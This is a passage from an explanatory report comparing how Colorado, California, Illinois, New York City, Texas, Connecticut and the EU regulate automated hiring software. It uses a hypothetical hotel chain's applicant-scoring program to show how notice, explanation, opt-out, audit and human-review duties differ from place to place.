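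If the hotel chain rejects a woman over a real career break, she gets an accurate explanation but no evidence that the program discriminates. The rule is suspicious because four times as many women as men have taken such a break, and she has no access to that figure. In Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, the journalist Hilke Schellmann describes job seekers as "none the wiser", because they get a rejection or hear nothing at all. Derek Mobley suspected discrimination after more than 100 rejections, but he could not see how those employers had treated other applicants.

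Detecting a moderate gap takes many applicants. If a program passes 50% of men and 40% of women, the impact ratio is 0.8. An analyst would need about 190 men and 190 women before the usual statistical test could rule out chance. A single hotel may never get that many applications for one job. The software company has far more data across all its customers, but as the front-desk and kitchen example showed, combining jobs can hide the gaps within each one.

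To find the pattern and judge whether it is unlawful, someone would need these records for each job:

- the result for every applicant, including those who got an interview
- applicants' race, sex and age, stored where recruiters cannot see them
- each score, the pass mark and the version of the program
- the information that raised or lowered each score
- evidence of whether the disputed criterion predicts good work

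Data on personal characteristics is usually the hardest to get. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports that many employers subject to New York's law do not track applicants' race and gender. Missing data also limited the pymetrics study and may hurt the plaintiffs in the Workday case. An employer can ask applicants to volunteer the information on a separate form. An analyst can also estimate race from names and addresses, but will misclassify some people.

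A law can require companies to report such data. Federal law makes many mortgage lenders report each applicant's race and sex and whether they approved the loan, so outsiders can compare refusal rates by race and sex. For most other consumer loans, federal rules generally forbid lenders to ask about race.

Colorado's new law does not require businesses to compare groups, so the compliance records it requires need not include anyone's sex or any selection rates.

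Applicants could try to build the evidence themselves by sending their explanations to a union or a legal clinic. If 50 women sent in explanations that all listed a career break as the reason, a lawyer would have good reason to investigate. But only people who suffer an adverse outcome are entitled to an explanation, so the collection would include no successful applicants and couldn't be used to calculate an interview rate. The lawyer would need the hotel chain's complete records to do that, and she could probably get them only by suing.

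## How do other places regulate the same decisions?

An employer that screens applicants with software faces different rules almost everywhere it hires. California's rules start on January 1, 2027, the same day as Colorado's. They give applicants stronger rights, but an employer can avoid the rules by having a trained person properly review each decision. Illinois prohibits discriminatory effects, while Texas prohibits only intentional discrimination. New York City requires audits, and Connecticut will require notices from October 2027. The European Union has the most demanding rules, but it postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. No other state appears to have enacted Colorado's 2024 model.

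Suppose the Denver hotel chain opens hotels in Los Angeles, Chicago, New York, Dallas, Hartford and Lisbon, and uses its scoring program for front-desk jobs in all of them. It could automatically reject everyone below 70 points, as it does in Denver, or have a trained manager read every application next to its score and then decide. All the rules in the table can apply to automatic rejections. The last column shows what happens if the manager decides.

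| Place | Core rule for hiring | Start | Enforcer | If a manager reads every file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Notice, explanation, correction, human review | January 1, 2027 | Attorney general | Usually applies |
| California, privacy rules | Notice, access, and often an opt-out or appeal | January 1, 2027 | Privacy agency, attorney general | Does not apply |
| California, civil rights rules | No discrimination through automated systems | October 1, 2025 | Civil Rights Department, individuals | Applies |
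| Illinois | No AI use with a discriminatory effect; notice | January 1, 2026 | Department of Human Rights, individuals | Applies |
| New York City | Yearly published bias audit; notice | July 2023 | Department of Consumer and Worker Protection | Applies only if the score dominates |
| Texas | No AI use intended to discriminate | January 1, 2026 | Attorney general | Applies |
| Connecticut | Notice | October 1, 2027 | Attorney general | Applies if the score is a substantial factor |
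| European Union | Risk controls, documentation, human oversight | December 2, 2027 | National authorities | Applies |

### A tool that Colorado covers and California does not

California's rules fall under its general privacy law. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) cover only technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making. Technology does this when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyze it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

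If the manager in Los Angeles meets those three conditions, the rules don't cover the program. The employment law firm Littler gives employers the same advice and adds that they may need written procedures and training for reviewers. If the same manager used the program on the same application in Denver, the chain would still have to give the applicant a notice and, after a rejection, an explanation, because Colorado presumes that a score influenced a decision if the manager saw it before deciding.

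A manager who approves the program's rejections without opening the files does not meet the second condition. Large employers therefore cannot easily avoid the rules this way, because they would have too many files to review. At the employers that Bommasani and colleagues studied, a position drew 2,404 applications on average, and the vendor's models rejected 41.8% of applications. Someone would have to review about 1,000 rejected applications per position, which would take about 84 hours at five minutes each.

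California originally planned a wider rule. The agency's *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* also covered technology that "substantially facilitate[s]" a human decision, which could have included the manager's use of the score. StateScoop reports that Governor Gavin Newsom and industry groups urged the agency not to overregulate. The agency narrowed the definition before adopting the rules in July 2025. The final version relies heavily on the reviewer's judgment. The University of Washington experiment found that people often follow biased recommendations, so a review could meet all three conditions and still reproduce the program's bias.

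### Which businesses California leaves out

California's rules apply only to for-profit businesses with yearly revenue above about $28 million, those that buy, sell or share the personal data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, and those that get at least half their revenue from selling or sharing such data. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the state had not yet published the exact revenue figure for 2027. A firm with two hotels in Los Angeles and $9 million in revenue would probably have no duties under these rules, but the same firm in Denver would have all the duties under Colorado's law.

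California's rules cover independent contractors as well as employees, while Colorado's cover only work that may create an employer-employee relationship. A delivery company that lets software choose its contract drivers without human involvement would have to comply in California. California's rules do not cover insurance or public benefits, both of which Colorado includes.

### Opting out, appealing, or neither

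Suppose Elena, the applicant whose career break the program got wrong, lived and applied in Los Angeles, and the chain automatically rejected applicants with low scores. Before or when it collected her data, the chain would have to tell her the program's specific purpose, which categories of data affect the score and how it uses the score. She could learn before applying that her employment history mattered, which Colorado's advance notice does not have to include.

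Elena might also be able to refuse the scoring. A business must normally let people opt out, and its notice must describe how it will make decisions about people who do. If she opted out before the chain scored her, it could not run the program on her application. If she opted out later, it would have to stop using the program on her data within 15 business days.

The chain does not have to offer an opt-out if it lets applicants appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. That person must consider whatever the applicant sends. Many employers will probably choose the appeal, since an opt-out requires a second selection process. Colorado's human review is similar, but a business there can refuse a review that is not commercially reasonable.

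A separate exception for hiring lets an employer offer neither if it uses the program solely to assess the applicant's ability to perform at work, and the program works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The chain would struggle to meet the first condition because its program marked Elena down for being likely to leave within a year, and California's definition of "performance at work" excludes an interest in finding another job.

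The second condition gives employers a reason to compare results for men and women, but the rules do not require it. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the agency removed a requirement that businesses describe certain evaluations of their systems, and instead said that businesses "may consider" such safeguards. The chain could therefore claim the exception without testing anything, though this would be risky if the agency investigated.

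After a rejection, California gives Elena a right to find out how the program processed her data and how the chain used the result, but she would have to ask. Colorado requires the chain to send her an explanation within 30 days, whether or not she asks. An employer that wants one procedure for both states would need to give California's fuller notice at the start and automatically send Colorado's explanation after a rejection.

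California has also kept a form of the assessment that Colorado dropped. A business that uses covered technology for hiring must weigh the risks to people's privacy against the benefits, and record the technology's logic and limits. Unlawful discrimination is one of the harms the business may consider. Certain assessments are due by December 31, 2027. Businesses will routinely send the agency facts such as the number of assessments they did and the kinds of data involved, but the agency can require them to submit the full reports within 30 days.

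### California's other employment rules

California's civil rights rules still apply to the chain even if a manager reads every file. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) is a separate set of rules under the state's employment discrimination law. It covers a process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision-making" about employment, as quoted in CalChamber's *What Employers Should Know About Automated-Decision System (ADS) Regulations Starting Oct 1*.

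California's rules on automated decisions cover disparate impact and define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one, according to Mondaq's *California's New AI and Automated Decision Rules*. The chain's career-break criterion could fit that definition. The rules also treat anyone who screens applicants for an employer as that employer's agent, which is close to Derek Mobley's theory in his lawsuit against Workday. Rejected applicants can sue under the state law behind the rules.

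In the fall of 2026 Newsom signed another law, the No Robo Bosses Act. *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (Maxwell, 2026) describes it as the country's first ban on firing decisions made by AI alone. The law also covers discipline, and it requires human verification when software assists in either kind of decision (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, 2026). It does not regulate hiring. The civil penalty is $500 (CDF Labor Law, 2026), though the state's labor commissioner can also seek a worker's reinstatement.

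### Illinois, New York City, Texas and Connecticut

Illinois added AI to its Human Rights Act through House Bill 3773. An employer violates the act if it uses AI in hiring or other employment decisions in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, or if it uses zip codes as a proxy for one. The employer must also give notice that it uses AI in these decisions. In Chicago, neither the hotel chain's good intentions nor a manager's involvement would be a defense.

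New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have the tool audited yearly and to notify candidates at least ten business days before using it. Under the city's rules, the law applies when an employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to override other conclusions. A chain whose manager reads every file could decide that it does none of these things and therefore publish nothing.

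Texas's House Bill 149 prohibits developing or using an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A gap between men's and women's interview rates is not enough to prove intent, so the career-break rule would probably not violate this law. The law also does not require private employers to tell applicants about the software. The attorney general must give businesses 60 days to fix a violation. Penalties start at $10,000 and can reach $200,000 for a violation that a business cannot fix. That is ten times Colorado's usual maximum, but the attorney general would rarely find the evidence of intent needed to collect it.

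Connecticut's governor signed Senate Bill 5 in late May 2026. The law covers a system whose output is "a substantial factor used to make or materially influence" an employment decision (Wiggin and Dana, *Connecticut Enacts New AI Legislation*, 2026). That definition combines the main tests of Colorado's old and new laws. According to Ogletree Deakins, employers will have to tell applicants and employees about such systems, and only the attorney general can enforce that requirement. The law also bars employers from citing their reliance on AI as a defense to discrimination claims.

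Connecticut's employment duties apply to systems deployed on or after October 1, 2027 (Holland & Knight, 2026). Some summaries give October 1, 2026, which is the start date for other parts of the law. The hotel chain might argue that a program it has used in Hartford since 2026 is exempt, although that reading would also exempt many of the tools now in use.

### The European Union's postponed date

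The EU's AI Act classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Its duties for such systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. An amending regulation that took effect on July 27 moved the start to December 2, 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). High-risk systems built into products have until August 2, 2028. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the delay is partly meant to give companies the technical standards and guidelines before they have to comply.

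From December 2027, the software company will have to manage the program's risks, examine its training data for bias, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The hotel chain in Lisbon will have to monitor the program, keep its logs, tell applicants that the chain uses it and assign trained people to oversee it. National authorities can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher.

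These duties will still apply to the program if a manager reviews its results. Separately, EU privacy law has restricted decisions based solely on automated processing since 2018. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A California employer can avoid the state's privacy rules by adding a competent reviewer, but in Europe it would also matter how much the score actually determined the result.

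### Did other states copy Colorado?

Several states considered Colorado's 2024 approach and rejected it. Governors vetoed the bills in California and Virginia. Texas lawmakers proposed a bill in December 2024, modeled partly on Colorado's law and the EU's, that would have regulated high-risk systems and required impact assessments. Companies called it too burdensome, and it did not advance. Its sponsor replaced it with the intent-based bill that became law in June 2025.

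Colorado based its 2024 Act on a Connecticut bill that stalled. Two years later, Connecticut passed a law that does not require risk assessments or mention "algorithmic discrimination", a term that Holland & Knight notes has drawn scrutiny elsewhere. Proskauer's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law* describes it as narrower than even Colorado's replacement law. The Connecticut law retains mainly some of the 2024 Act's vocabulary and the idea that people should know when software helps make decisions about them.

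### Intent or effect

The evidence on hiring software supports rules that cover unequal effects. The racial gaps in the pymetrics study arose even though the vendor tried to remove bias, so a ban on intentional discrimination would probably not apply to them. Texas employers are still subject to federal law, which covers unequal effects, so the new state law adds little protection for applicants there.

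Rules based on a decision's effects can pressure employers to adjust legitimate results, as the Justice Department argues in the xAI case. A defense for job-related criteria, like the one in federal law, reduces that pressure.

### Prevention or explanation

Colorado and Connecticut require companies to inform people, while New York City and the EU require companies to check their systems. California requires some of both but exempts decisions with real human involvement. An applicant can spot a wrong date from an explanation, but detecting an unfair rule requires a check across many applicants.

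Preventive rules are harder to put into practice. Colorado postponed its preventive duties and then repealed them, and the EU delayed its own by 16 months. New York City postponed enforcement of its audit law from January to July 2023 and left employers to decide whether they needed an audit. So nobody has results from a broad preventive law for private employers. California's first assessments may provide some of the earliest evidence in the United States.

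### Public or private enforcement

Most of these places let people sue over discrimination but leave enforcement of notice rules to a public agency. Illinois is the exception because it treats a missing notice as a civil rights violation. A worker there can file a complaint with the Department of Human Rights and may later go to court, although the notice clause mentions only employees. Colorado's lawmakers could learn from Illinois whether such complaints uncover undisclosed software or mostly produce disputes about paperwork. Colorado's own data will not show this, because an applicant there who discovers a missing notice can only report it to the attorney general.
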